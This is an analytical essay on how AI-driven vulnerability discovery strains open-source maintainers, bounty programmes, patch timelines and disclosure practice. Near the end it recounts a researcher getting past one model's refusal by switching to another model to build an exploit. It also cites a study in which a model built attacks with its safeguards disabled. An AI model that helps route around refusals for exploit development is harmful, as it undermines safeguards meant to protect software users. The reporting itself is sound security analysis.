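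Some evidence suggests that people who receive vulnerability reports are already stretched. In a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects, 83% were concerned about the upkeep that comes with a high volume of component updates, and 44% felt prepared for it. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), whose author runs one of the survey's sponsors, reports these figures and links the workload partly to AI coding tools. Of the organisations and projects surveyed, 60% said these tools had increased the number of outside components in their code, so trivial CVEs account for at most part of the workload.

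Maintainers postpone other work to handle the reports. Stenberg wrote in May that the reports took priority over everything else in the project. The delayed work could include the slow restructuring that prevents flaws, which is easy to put off because nobody sends a reminder when it falls behind. For several years curl's developers have been replacing internal pointers, which hold memory addresses, with identifiers that the program looks up each time it needs an object. The high-severity flaw of September 2026 came from a pointer to memory that curl had already released, the kind of mistake this restructuring makes less likely.

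Tired maintainers may also dismiss a real vulnerability. These errors are hard to count because a wrongly closed report looks like a correctly closed one until somebody reports the flaw again or exploits it. Reassuringly, curl's team confirmed the September flaw within hours of receiving the report, even while badly overloaded, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. But that report had an excellent explanation and a complete reproducer, so it was probably among the hardest to overlook.

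The most serious harm would be losing maintainers altogether. In an older survey, described in Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, 22% of maintainers had quit one of their projects and another 36% had considered it. Their main reasons were competing priorities (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%). Many maintainers were already considering leaving before AI-written reports became common. Extra pressure could push some of them out, but AI won't be the reason for every future departure.

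### What maintainers report about AI and burnout

The most relevant recent survey is the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026). It covers 234 contributors and maintainers and is mainly about proposed code changes, with questions on their volume and quality, review times, and projects' rules for AI.

Among the maintainers surveyed, 59% said contributions had increased since the rise of generative AI. In projects with more than 50 contributors, 69% said so, and 64% said reviews now took longer. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality "AI slop", or 31% in the large projects. Burnout was the top concern for maintainers of large projects, at 63%, while those of smaller projects worried most about code quality.

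A large project may not suffer less, even though it has more reviewers. A well-known project also attracts more strangers, and few people may be qualified to judge a particular piece of its code. Carter, who heads the foundation's research, writes in a blog post with the same title as the report that reviewers increasingly see submissions that look clean at first but lack architectural context, coherence or proper testing.

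The survey is better evidence of how maintainers feel than of how much slop they receive. Maintainers can report their own burnout directly, and they can probably tell whether reviews have become slower. Estimating a percentage from memory is harder, and bad contributions are easier to remember than routine ones. *Red Hat Funded a Report That Estimates 25% of PRs Are AI* (Rudra, 2026) notes that only 111 people gave the estimate behind the 25% figure. The foundation recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social media and through partners such as Red Hat, which sponsored the research. People with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer, and those who had already given up on open source were unlikely to see the invitation.

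Other data also give reason for caution. If slop makes up a quarter of pull requests and adds to the usual number, it increases the total by a third. Afroz, Miller and colleagues found an increase of only 6.8% over the expected number in 2025. Slop may have grown a lot since then or replaced some ordinary contributions, or the respondents' projects may attract more of it. It is also unclear what everyone counted. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes the share in large projects as changes that are "low quality or AI-generated", which could include good work done with AI.

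In large projects, burnout's lead over code quality, 63% to 60%, is too small to mean much. Even if 100 of their maintainers had answered, the difference would be three people. The survey supports the claim that many maintainers, especially in large projects, feel overloaded, but it cannot show how many hours they lose to vulnerability reports. At curl, those reports had become almost free of slop by the time the foundation published its results.

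### Ending payment

Curl stopped paying for reports to remove the temptation to send bad ones. Stenberg had warned that many might keep coming anyway, because many reporters seemed to believe they were helping. He also expected to lose some skilled researchers.

Data from Google give an idea of what such a loss could mean. In July 2024, the company raised its top rewards for flaws in its own products by up to 200%. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the months before and after. Google received about 13 more valid vulnerabilities a month, a 37% increase, although the evidence that the higher rewards caused the overall increase is inconclusive. The effect on high-value flaws was clearer. Experienced researchers shifted to these, and the programme attracted a few very productive newcomers.

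Ending payment might reverse this and drive away a project's best reporters first. But Google pays far more than an open-source project can, and it changed its rewards before AI tools were common in bug hunting. The study also counts only valid vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show whether higher rewards attracted more invalid reports. Curl received more good reports after it stopped paying, so the gain from AI was evidently larger than any loss of skilled researchers.

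The Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded HackerOne scheme that pays people who find flaws in open-source software, paused its payments for a different reason. It had spent 80% of its payouts on new discoveries and 20% on supporting repairs. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne said AI had shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them, which is a reason to stop paying for discoveries even if every report is correct.

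Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, had paid reporters through the scheme since 2016 and had no money of its own to continue. Its team still accepts and triages reports, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. The pause therefore saved the donors money but did not directly reduce the volunteers' work. It would help them only if fewer people sent reports or the scheme moved the money to repairs.

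### Reputation, deposits and required reproducers

Node.js had already restricted who could report. Its team received more than 30 invalid reports in about a month around the turn of the year. At three hours each, that is over 90 hours of work. It then began to require a HackerOne Signal score of at least 1.0, which a reporter earns through a record of good reports (Node.js, *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Since 19 February 2026, newcomers without a score have had to contact the security team through a chat service instead.

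Because a new account has no record, a minimum score stops people from evading a ban by opening one, as they could at curl. It also turns away honest newcomers unless they are determined enough to use the chat service. This would affect curl strongly, because most of its reports come from first-time reporters, though some of them will have earned a score elsewhere. The OpenJS Foundation's *OpenJS Security Update Q1 26* (2026) calls the Node.js rule critical, but the foundation is judging its own project, and a comparison of valid reports before and after the rule would be better evidence.

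Bounty platforms have tried other barriers. Oyama and colleagues write that Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they earn their first payment. Cantina asks for a deposit with each report. It keeps the deposit if the report is spam and refunds it if the reporter made an honest mistake.

A deposit can work because mass submission depends on each attempt being nearly free. If a chatbot's report has a 1% chance of earning $500, it is worth $5 on average, so a $6 deposit that the sender loses whenever a report fails would make sending it a losing bet. A careful researcher with a 50% chance would hardly notice the deposit. But someone has to decide which failed reports were honest mistakes, and deposits are hardest on people without ordinary bank accounts. Stenberg thinks a fee would be hostile in a project that wants to be open, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system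 for collecting one. The calculation also changes if a project pays no bounty, because people who send reports for recognition have no prize money to weigh against the deposit.

Requiring a reproducer is better justified, because someone has to make one anyway. As Stenberg points out, a report without one leaves that work to the maintainers, who also need the reproducer to test the fix. In a study by Liu, Lyu and colleagues, reports were more likely to be valid when the reporter had used AI to reproduce or test the bug, which is consistent with a benefit.

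GitHub introduced such a requirement for flaws in its own service in May 2026. Two months later it split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*), so the requirement evidently did not solve the whole problem. AI tools can now build reproducers easily, and a working reproducer does not prove that a bug is a vulnerability. The rule therefore works well against the invented crashes of 2025 but less well against the trivial bugs of 2026.

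A rule that reports must prove exploitability can be harmful if applied rigidly. The security company GitGuardian reported private keys that organisations had leaked by accident. Reviewers closed some of these reports as merely informative because GitGuardian had not shown that an attacker could exploit the keys. To show this, GitGuardian would have had to use the keys, which could itself have been an attack.

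### A model of barriers that drive off good reporters

Oyama and colleagues ask when such barriers benefit a company that pays for vulnerability reports. They extend an economic model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, in which researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws.

In the model, the company first announces a bounty. Researchers then decide whether to take part, knowing that the platform's rules require something of them, such as a deposit or the time to build a demonstration. These burdens are combined into one number, the friction. Researchers compete for the same flaws, so each can expect to earn less as more of them join. They keep joining until the expected gain, minus the effort of searching, equals the friction, so more friction means fewer researchers. Attackers never use the platform and face none of this friction, so they find more of the flaws first when fewer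 researchers are searching.

The company's cost has three parts:

cost = damage from flaws that attackers find first + bounties + triage

The total triage burden equals the researchers' total search effort multiplied by β, the burden per unit of effort. In the main example, extra friction cuts the number of researchers from about 26 to 9 and their total effort from 9.25 to 3.68 units.

| Triage burden (β) | Cost with low friction | Cost with high friction | Change |
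|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |

If triage is free, the barrier leaves the company 1.18 worse off, because the extra damage exceeds the savings on bounties. Otherwise the company also saves 5.57 × β on triage, so the barrier benefits it overall only when β is above 1.18 ÷ 5.57, or about 0.21. At lower values, the savings on bounties and triage are smaller than the extra damage.

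The threshold rises with the cost of a successful attack. It is 0.12 if an attack costs a third as much as in the main example, and 0.85 if it costs a little over three times as much. Companies with the most to lose therefore have the most reason to avoid driving researchers away. The platform might not notice the damage, because each remaining researcher faces less competition and succeeds more often.

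These results depend on the company leaving its bounty unchanged. If it can adjust the bounty freely, friction never helps in the main example, because the company could get fewer reports by paying less.

The model also leaves out the worthless reports that the rules are meant to stop. All its reports come from skilled researchers, and each takes the same effort to process. It therefore covers the harm barriers do to good reporters but not the barriers' main benefit, as Oyama and colleagues acknowledge. The numbers are illustrative, so nobody can use them to look up the answer for a particular project from its β.

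The assumption of a race is also debatable. One set of estimates cited in the paper suggests that someone else found under 1% of flaws within 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. If attackers mostly look for different flaws, a project loses less protection when researchers leave. AI may have made the assumption more realistic, since several people now often find the same Linux kernel bug on the same day.

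The model needs another change for open-source projects. A company pays for triage and at least some of the damage from an attack, but when attackers exploit the image library, most of the damage falls on people with phones. The volunteers save time by raising the barrier to reports and bear little of the added risk, so they may set it higher than users would want. They are still entitled to protect their time, and users would be worse off if the volunteers quit. Firms that rely on the library therefore have a reason to pay for its triage.

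Oyama and colleagues also offer a test that companies can apply to their own records. A barrier has certainly helped if it saved more than the cost of an attack multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. Suppose a barrier saves the phone maker's bounty programme $60,000 but leads to two fewer such reports. If an attack costs $20,000, the company lost at most $40,000, so the barrier helped. If an attack costs $1 million, the test is inconclusive, because attackers may never find the two flaws.

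### Using AI to triage reports

The model supports using a filter that stops bad reports without inconveniencing good reporters. Many maintainers are looking to AI for this. Zorz reports that three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey use it to help vet contributions, mostly to summarise changes or look for logic errors.

In a test by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5 identified 86% of invalid reports about leaked information and wrongly rejected 11% of valid ones when it had similar past reports to learn from. If the image library received 100 reports, 15 of which described vulnerabilities, a filter that performed equally well would spare the maintainers about 73 of the 85 invalid reports but wrongly reject about two of the valid ones.

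| | No filter | AI filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reports left for people to read | 100 | about 25 |
| Reading time at 3 hours each | 300 hours | about 75 hours |
| Vulnerabilities among them | 15 | about 13 |
| Hours per vulnerability | 20 | under 6 |

The filter would save 225 hours but miss one or two vulnerabilities. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious they are, which nobody would know without reading the rejected reports. Using the model to rank reports instead of rejecting them, or having someone check a random sample of the rejections, would be safer. However, ranking alone does not shorten the queue, so an overloaded team would still have to leave the lowest-ranked reports unread.

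The real saving would probably be smaller at curl, because many of the reports that aren't vulnerabilities describe ordinary bugs that the team wants to know about. Models are also weakest at judging whether a real bug matters for security, and that judgment now takes up much of the maintainers' time.

### Paying for more time

The remaining remedy is to give maintainers more time. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google and OpenAI pledged a combined $12.5 million to the Linux Foundation's open-source security work. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* describes the purpose as helping maintainers use AI security tools within their existing routines and making critical projects more secure.

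At about $72 an hour, the rate implied by Contrast's example, the pledge would pay for 174,000 hours of triage, enough for some 58,000 reports at three hours each. By November, Anthropic alone had about 32,900 candidates that it had not reported. Triaging those would use more than half of the money before anyone fixed a flaw, and the donors also intend it for other things.

Funding is also uneven across open source. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in 2024 the Linux Foundation took in $292 million and the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million. The pledge equals about 4% of the Linux Foundation's income and five times Apache's. How much it helps will depend on whether it reaches projects beyond the best-funded ones.

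Kroah-Hartman, who helps handle the kernel's reports, said grant funding alone would not solve the problem, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*. He was more hopeful about the foundation's staff helping overworked maintainers process reports. Stenberg would like companies that use curl to buy support contracts so the project can pay more developers. Either approach adds people who can learn a project's code, which a single grant may not do.

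On top of the joint pledge, GitHub promised $5.5 million in funding and credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to a fund that trains maintainers in security. GitHub reports that the fund has supported 138 projects, which have issued 191 new CVEs and found more than 600 leaked passwords and keys. These figures count problems found, which benefits users, but each CVE also gave its maintainers more work. To learn whether the money also reduces the burden, GitHub would have to ask maintainers to record their hours on reports before and after they receive the money.

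## How long fixes take and when they reach users

Users stay exposed to a flaw through five waits: from discovery to report, report to verdict, verdict to merged fix, merged fix to release, and release to installation. More paid hours for maintainers would shorten only some of these. Public data rarely cover more than one or two of the waits for the same flaws, so any overall picture has to combine several sources.

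*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of how fast AI can turn published fixes into attacks, gives figures for Firefox and Windows. Willison (2026) quotes dates for a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates is used by more than 70% of websites. The dates come from Wiz, the Google-owned security company that used AI to find the flaw.

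| Wait | AI-found flaws | Other or mixed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery to report | PHP: 5 days | no figure |
| Report to verdict | curl's worst flaw of 2026: hours; PHP: 28 days to an acknowledgement | no figure |
| Verdict to merged fix (figures include earlier waits) | Serious flaws found by Anthropic: 2 weeks on average, among those patched by May | Fixed within 90 days: 26% of syzbot's reports, 71% of OSS-Fuzz's |
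| Merged fix to release | GitHub's pilot: 14 of 55 fixes released by mid-November | Firefox: 19 days (median of 18 fixes) |
| Release to installation | no separate figure | Windows Autopatch: 7 days to reach 90% of devices |

We cannot tell from these figures whether maintainers fix AI-found flaws faster or slower than others, because the two columns never measure the same wait in the same way. The last two waits should hardly depend on who or what found the flaw, since a project puts all its finished fixes into the same release and users install them together.

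Waiting for a CVE number can add a further delay. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage. Rclone received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026, according to Willison (2026). Craig-Wood says that GitHub used to assign a CVE number within two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so he publishes fixed versions with the note "CVE-PENDING". A company that decides what to update by checking a list of CVEs may overlook such a version for weeks.

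### Two flaws with public dates

CVE-2026-92392, curl's first high-severity vulnerability in three years, shows how long a fix can take when almost everything goes well. Wiz's flaw in PHP is one of two that researchers named PHP2Shell. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, reports a severity of 9.2 out of 10 for both and writes that they let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

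| Step in 2026 | CVE-2026-92392 in curl | PHP2Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 15 September | 24 August |
| First response | Confirmed the same day, within hours | Acknowledged on 21 September |
| Release with the fix | 14 October | 21 October |
| Report to release | 29 days | 58 days |

curl normally publishes a new version every eight weeks, which would have put the next one on 28 October. Stenberg writes that the team saw at once how serious the flaw was, but did not want to cause new mistakes by hurrying too much. It cut the cycle to six weeks, which saved users 14 days and still left time to finish many other fixes for the same release.

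The week before the 14 October release, Stenberg announced the date, the CVE number and the severity, but no details of the flaw. The team also planned to alert its paying customers and a private mailing list for operating-system distributors in advance. The release did not protect everyone immediately, since makers of cars and televisions still had to put the new version of curl into their own products.

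The 29-day wait looks reasonable because the attack was hard to carry out. The victim had to upload roughly 135 kilobytes to a malicious server, and the program's memory had to be arranged in a particular way that differs between systems. Stenberg thinks a crash was much more likely than a successful attack.

The PHP team took twice as long, 58 days, and didn't acknowledge the report until 28 days had passed. According to Wiz's timeline, work on a coordinated fix began only after that.

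The first PHP fix was also incomplete. On 19 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP had released another patch for PHP2Shell, along with fixes for other critical flaws. The complete fix therefore came almost three months after the report, but a programme that records only the first patch would enter 58 days.

### Why the average of finished fixes misleads

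In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such flaws that the company had reported, or 14%. The average cannot include the other 455, which were still unpatched. If each of those took 90 days to patch, the average for all 530 would be about 79 days.

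The average time taken by completed fixes is almost always too low while a programme is young. A flaw reported three weeks ago is included only if it was fixed within three weeks, so slower fixes are not yet counted. The share of reports fixed so far has a similar weakness because it counts yesterday's unfixed reports as failures.

A survival curve avoids both problems. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live after treatment when many are still alive at the end of the study. For vulnerability reports, it shows the share still unfixed after a given number of days. Each report stays in the calculation only for as long as it was observed.

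Suppose a company sent 40 reports 90 days ago, 30 reports 60 days ago and 30 reports 30 days ago. Maintainers have fixed 40 of the 100.

| Days since report | Open at the start and observed throughout | Fixed in this period | Share still open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| 31–60 | 56 | 14 | 80% × 42/56 = 60% |
| 61–90 | 24 | 6 | 60% × 18/24 = 45% |

All 100 reports have been out for at least 30 days, and maintainers fixed 20 of them within that time, including six from the newest batch. The other 24 reports in that batch are only 30 days old, so their later outcomes are unknown and they are left out of the second period. Of the 56 reports that remain, maintainers fixed 14, so a report that was open after 30 days had a 75% chance of still being open after 60. Multiplying the chances of staying open in each period gives the curve.

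An estimated 55% of reports get a fix within 90 days, and the estimated median time to a fix is more than 60 days. If the fixes came on average in the middle of each period, the mean time for the 40 reports already fixed is about 35 days. The company could truthfully publish that figure, but it would lead readers to think that maintainers work about twice as fast as they do.

The method assumes that maintainers will treat newer reports as they treated older ones. This may be wrong if queues are growing or if a company reports its most serious findings first. Fixes would then take longer than estimated. Rejected reports also need to be counted separately, since maintainers will never fix them. Counting them as "still waiting" would make maintainers look slow on reports they have already dealt with.

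### What the ledger's dates allow

Anthropic's public ledger lacks the dates needed for such a curve, which are when Anthropic sent each report and when the maintainers fixed the flaw. For a finding that is still private, Anthropic publishes the date of discovery but not the date of the report. Complete records exist mainly for findings whose details are already public, and a curve based on those would, like the simple average, leave out most of the open cases.

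Some of the published dates have also changed meaning. Until August, each finding's page had a date labelled "Reported to tracker". That label is now "Discovered or logged", and the date can be earlier than the report to the tracker. Anthropic corrects wrong patch dates when it notices them. A time zone change also moved some dates by a day, which hardly matters over a month or more. The bulk updates that Garrity criticised are a bigger problem for anyone measuring when details became public.

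The totals give a rough limit on the share of reports fixed within 90 days. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May, and all of them were more than 90 days old by 26 August, when it counted 421 patches. Even if all the patches were for these reports, maintainers had fixed only 26% of them. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the patches must have been for later reports. It can hardly be below 6%, the share that maintainers had already fixed by 22 May, when the programme was only a few months old.

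The upper limit could be higher because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers make without an announcement, and because some of its reports were duplicates. If a third of the unreviewed reports repeated another finding, about 1,220 distinct flaws remain and the limit rises to 35%. Either way, most of these flaws probably had no known fix after 90 days. The totals are too coarse for useful estimates at 30 or 60 days.

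Anthropic could close this gap without helping attackers by publishing, for each month, how many reports it sent and how many of those had a fix after 30, 60 and 90 days. Ideally, it would add separate rows for serious flaws and for reports that a security firm had reviewed.

### Fixed in the code but missing from the release

A merged fix sometimes takes a long time to reach users. On 20 February 2026, Malcolm looked up the fixes for flaws that Anthropic had publicly described in three projects (*OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, 2026). The fix for cgif, a library for GIF images, had been released. The fix for Ghostscript, a widely used program for processing PDF files, was in the project's public code but not in its latest release, which dated from September 2025. Users of that release were therefore still vulnerable, even though both the flaw and its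 fix were public.

A fix may also fail to reach older versions that the project still supports. Suppose the image library's volunteers are working on version 4 while the phone maker's photo app uses version 3. The volunteers add the size check to version 4. To protect the app, somebody must also copy the check into version 3, which is called backporting, and publish an update. If nobody does, millions of phones remain open to attack even though the project has a fix and perhaps an advisory.

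Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, searches for such omissions. In the interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he said that maintainers usually know they are fixing a vulnerability, and that the change often mentions a security advisory number. This made the most serious cases easy for him to find, and attackers can run the same search. He blames the omissions on backporting being manual work. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, small teams concentrate on features, and some projects have a label for changes that need backporting but never use it.

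Nisimi puts his results "in the thousands", but they come from an automated scan, so the number of confirmed vulnerabilities may be much smaller. His employer also sells security products. The mechanism is still plausible, and any fix rate that counts a flaw as fixed once the patch is merged will miss it. AI could help here with little risk by comparing a project's fixes with its supported versions, because the maintainers have already established that those flaws are real.

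### From a public fix to an attack

Delays in installing public fixes matter more now because AI can use a fix to work out how to attack machines that lack it. The image library's fix adds a check that width times height fits into 32 bits, so anyone who reads it knows to try an image that fails the check. Researchers call a flaw an N-day when its fix is public but some machines still lack it. Turning an N-day into an attack used to take scarce experts a long time. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, it took a month or more for 16 of 25 such flaws.

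Xiao and colleagues gave several Claude models 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each fix, a model received the changed code without its test, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. For 14 of the 18 fixes, Mythos Preview wrote a script that crashed only the unfixed engine. For eight of these, it also built an attack that ran code on the machine. The first attack took just under an hour, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a model available to the public, built two such attacks with its safeguards switched off.

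The median time between the publication of these fixes and the Firefox release that contained them was 19 days. Mozilla is quick by industry standards, and Firefox downloads updates automatically, so other software probably leaves attackers more time.

The experiment was easier than a real attack in two ways. The models were given changes already identified as vulnerability fixes, whereas a real attacker has to find these among everything else Mozilla merges. The models also attacked the engine on its own, without the sandbox that contains it in Firefox. "Under an hour" is therefore the time for one difficult part of an attack on Firefox users, and it was the best result among 18 fixes with several attempts at each.

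Hiding the source code gave little protection. Xiao and colleagues also tested 21 fixes for the core of Windows, where an attacker sees only the compiled program. Mythos Preview built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model crashed the system with 13 of those. An attacker would already need access to the computer, but criminals often get it by tricking an employee.

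On the usual schedule of Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's update service for organisations, all eight attacks would have been ready before the first device received the update. The service takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues think this schedule is probably relatively fast. Medical devices and industrial machines can wait far longer for an update, because their operators can only install one at planned times or depend on the manufacturer for it.

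A short time to merge therefore doesn't always mean that users are safer. If a project merges a fix in public on the day of the report and releases it three weeks later, attackers can study it for three weeks before users can update. A project that works in private for a month and then publishes the fix and the release together looks slower, but attackers can't study the fix until users can update. Since October, curl has accepted the gap between public fix and release for minor flaws, but it still keeps fixes for serious ones private. Mozilla is shortening the gap by releasing small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

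### Do private disclosure periods still work?

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the programming language OCaml, believes attackers no longer need to see a finished fix. Willison describes how OCaml developers shared a security patch for discussion, which normally takes a few days, with a release to follow within a week or two. Within about ten minutes, a website received requests that tried the kind of attack the patch was meant to prevent, which asks a server for files outside the folder it is supposed to share. Madhavapeddy concludes that automated tools monitor public code.

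He then had his own AI agents look for the flaw. He knew only roughly what it was about, but they found a way to exploit it. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), he says he could have been using the attack "well before the public patch was available". Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which suggests that one company's safeguards offer limited protection. If a rumour is enough to find an exploit, a period of secrecy that many people know about protects users much less than it did. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his remedy as faster patching and releases.

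The ten-minute episode is weaker evidence than the experiment because bots send requests of this kind to websites all day, so the timing could be a coincidence. The experiment does not depend on guessing what strangers were doing, but it involved only one flaw and one researcher who knew the code well.

Both also began with a hint. They show that half-public handling has become dangerous, which is a reason to discuss serious patches in private rather than to abandon privacy. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) draws this conclusion. It allows a project to announce the date of a coming security release but never the affected component or versions, because vague teasers invite people to look for the vulnerability. It also warns maintainers not to go silent on reporters, who may eventually get frustrated and publish on their own.

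Strict secrecy can fail in other ways, as happened with PHP2Shell two months later. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that details leaked one day before the planned disclosure. But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws three days before that leak and four days before the patches. Either details had leaked earlier or someone had found a flaw independently.

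Independent discovery is quite possible. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, credits the discovery to researchers at Calif, who had access to restricted OpenAI models, and mentions Wiz only as one of several organisations that verified it. Wiz dates its own discovery to 19 August. The two accounts may differ only in how they assign credit, but if both teams found the flaws in the same month, a third could have too.

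Even so, the private period probably did far more good than harm. If Wiz had published its findings on 24 August, attackers would have had 58 days to use them against sites that had no patch. The known attempts began in the last four of those days. This comparison may overstate the benefit of secrecy, since it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and there is no public count of how many organisations the attackers broke into. It would take many unnoticed attacks to reverse the conclusion, though. The advance notice also let many site owners take their pages offline until the patch arrived.

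Keeping a report private helps more when others are slow to find the same flaw, as seems to have been the case with Aisle's OpenSSL flaws, than in the Linux kernel, where others often find it in about a day. Working in private also takes effort and leaves fewer reviewers, which may be why PHP's first patch was incomplete. For a minor flaw, these drawbacks may outweigh the protection that secrecy gives. Madhavapeddy's own community, OCaml, still asks for private reports of high-impact issues but accepts low-impact ones in public.

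The right length for the private period is harder to settle. Anthropic will apply a 30-day limit to serious flaws it reports from January 2027 onward. That limit would have covered the fix for CVE-2026-92392 with one day to spare. On curl's original schedule, the fix would have come 43 days after the report, so it would have needed the policy's 14-day extension. For PHP2Shell, the 30-day limit would have expired on 23 September, two days after the maintainers began work on a fix. Publishing then would have been reckless, and a finder would almost certainly have granted more time.

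A deadline of this kind helps most if it makes people start sooner. Under its new policy, Anthropic will turn to an outside coordinator if a maintainer has not responded within 15 days. For PHP2Shell, those 15 days would have ended on 8 September. If the coordinator had found someone to begin the fix that day, and the work had taken the same 30 days, the patch would have been ready on 8 October, nine days before the first known attempt to exploit the flaws.

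## Counting fixes and burden in a net assessment

A fix protects the people who install it, but publishing it also shows attackers how to break into machines that lack it. Finding a flaw can therefore leave users worse off if many update slowly and attackers would never have found it themselves. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), the security engineer Eric Rescorla argued that this might well be the usual outcome. Anyone assessing whether AI discovery has helped defenders has to estimate the same quantities he did.

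### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

Rescorla compares two possible histories of a flaw. In one, a researcher finds it and the vendor publishes the flaw and the fix together. Attackers then exploit it on machines that haven't been updated, causing some public damage. In the other, an attacker finds the flaw and uses it secretly until it comes to light, and the public damage then follows as before.

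Let p be the chance that an attacker will find a flaw if the researcher keeps quiet about it. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

p × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage

Suppose attackers would do $50,000 of damage with the image library's flaw while it was secret, and $100,000 after the fix came out. Disclosing the flaw is then worthwhile only if p is above two thirds (100,000 ÷ 150,000). If most phones updated themselves within days, cutting the damage after the fix to $10,000, disclosure would be worthwhile if p were above one sixth.

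Rescorla thought p was small because researchers hardly seemed to be depleting the supply of flaws. If they were, they should find fewer flaws in a program as it ages. He looked for this decline in Windows NT 4.0 and three other operating systems and found no reliable evidence of it. The fastest decline he could get from his data, using assumptions that favoured disclosure, was a halving of the remaining flaws about every two and a half years.

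Even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, keeping a flaw secret postpones the damage, and people generally prefer harm later to harm now. If harm counts for 3% less with each year of delay, disclosure is worthwhile only when a flaw that attackers find first does at least 12% more damage in total than one that is disclosed first. At 12% a year, the difference has to be at least 52%. Rescorla doubted that it was so large, because victims soon notice a heavily used secret flaw, while many users take months to install a fix.

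His conclusion was tentative. He said his data was in bad shape, recommended only somewhat less emphasis on finding flaws, and excluded research into new kinds of flaw from his argument. He also wrote that faster patching would strengthen the case for disclosure and faster attacks would weaken it. Both have happened since. Browsers now update themselves, and AI can turn some published fixes into attacks within hours.

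### How often two people find the same flaw

Several researchers have since tried to measure p, or something close to it. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) checked whom Microsoft had credited in its security bulletins. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), written for the research institute RAND, studied a private collection of more than 200 secret exploits. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports for Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) counted duplicates among more than 31,000 reports for Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome.

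| Study | Flaws | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 Microsoft flaws with a credited finder | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Secret exploits, 2002–2016 | 5.7% within a year |
| Herr and colleagues | More than 2,600 flaws | 12.7% overall; Chrome 10.8%, Android 21.9% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, released versions | 8.6% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, released versions | 9.3% |

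These rates depend heavily on what the researchers counted. Herr and colleagues lowered their published rates after removing duplicates that Google's own testing system had generated and repeat reports from the same person. Ozment could see a second finder only if that person reported the flaw while Microsoft was still working on a fix, which usually took less than three months. RAND's collection covers a much longer period. According to CyberScoop, outsiders had found 0.87% of its flaws after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. But RAND could count a flaw as found by outsiders only if it became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of secrecy worry most about adversaries who find the same flaw and also keep it secret.

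The studies show that rediscovery is common enough to matter, but they don't refute Rescorla's wider argument. If p is 12.7%, his inequality holds only when the secret damage is almost seven times the public damage. If p is 40%, the secret damage has to be 1.5 times as large. Those ratios are plausible for a flaw that spies would use against a few valuable targets, but less so for one that criminals would use against everyone as soon as the fix came out.

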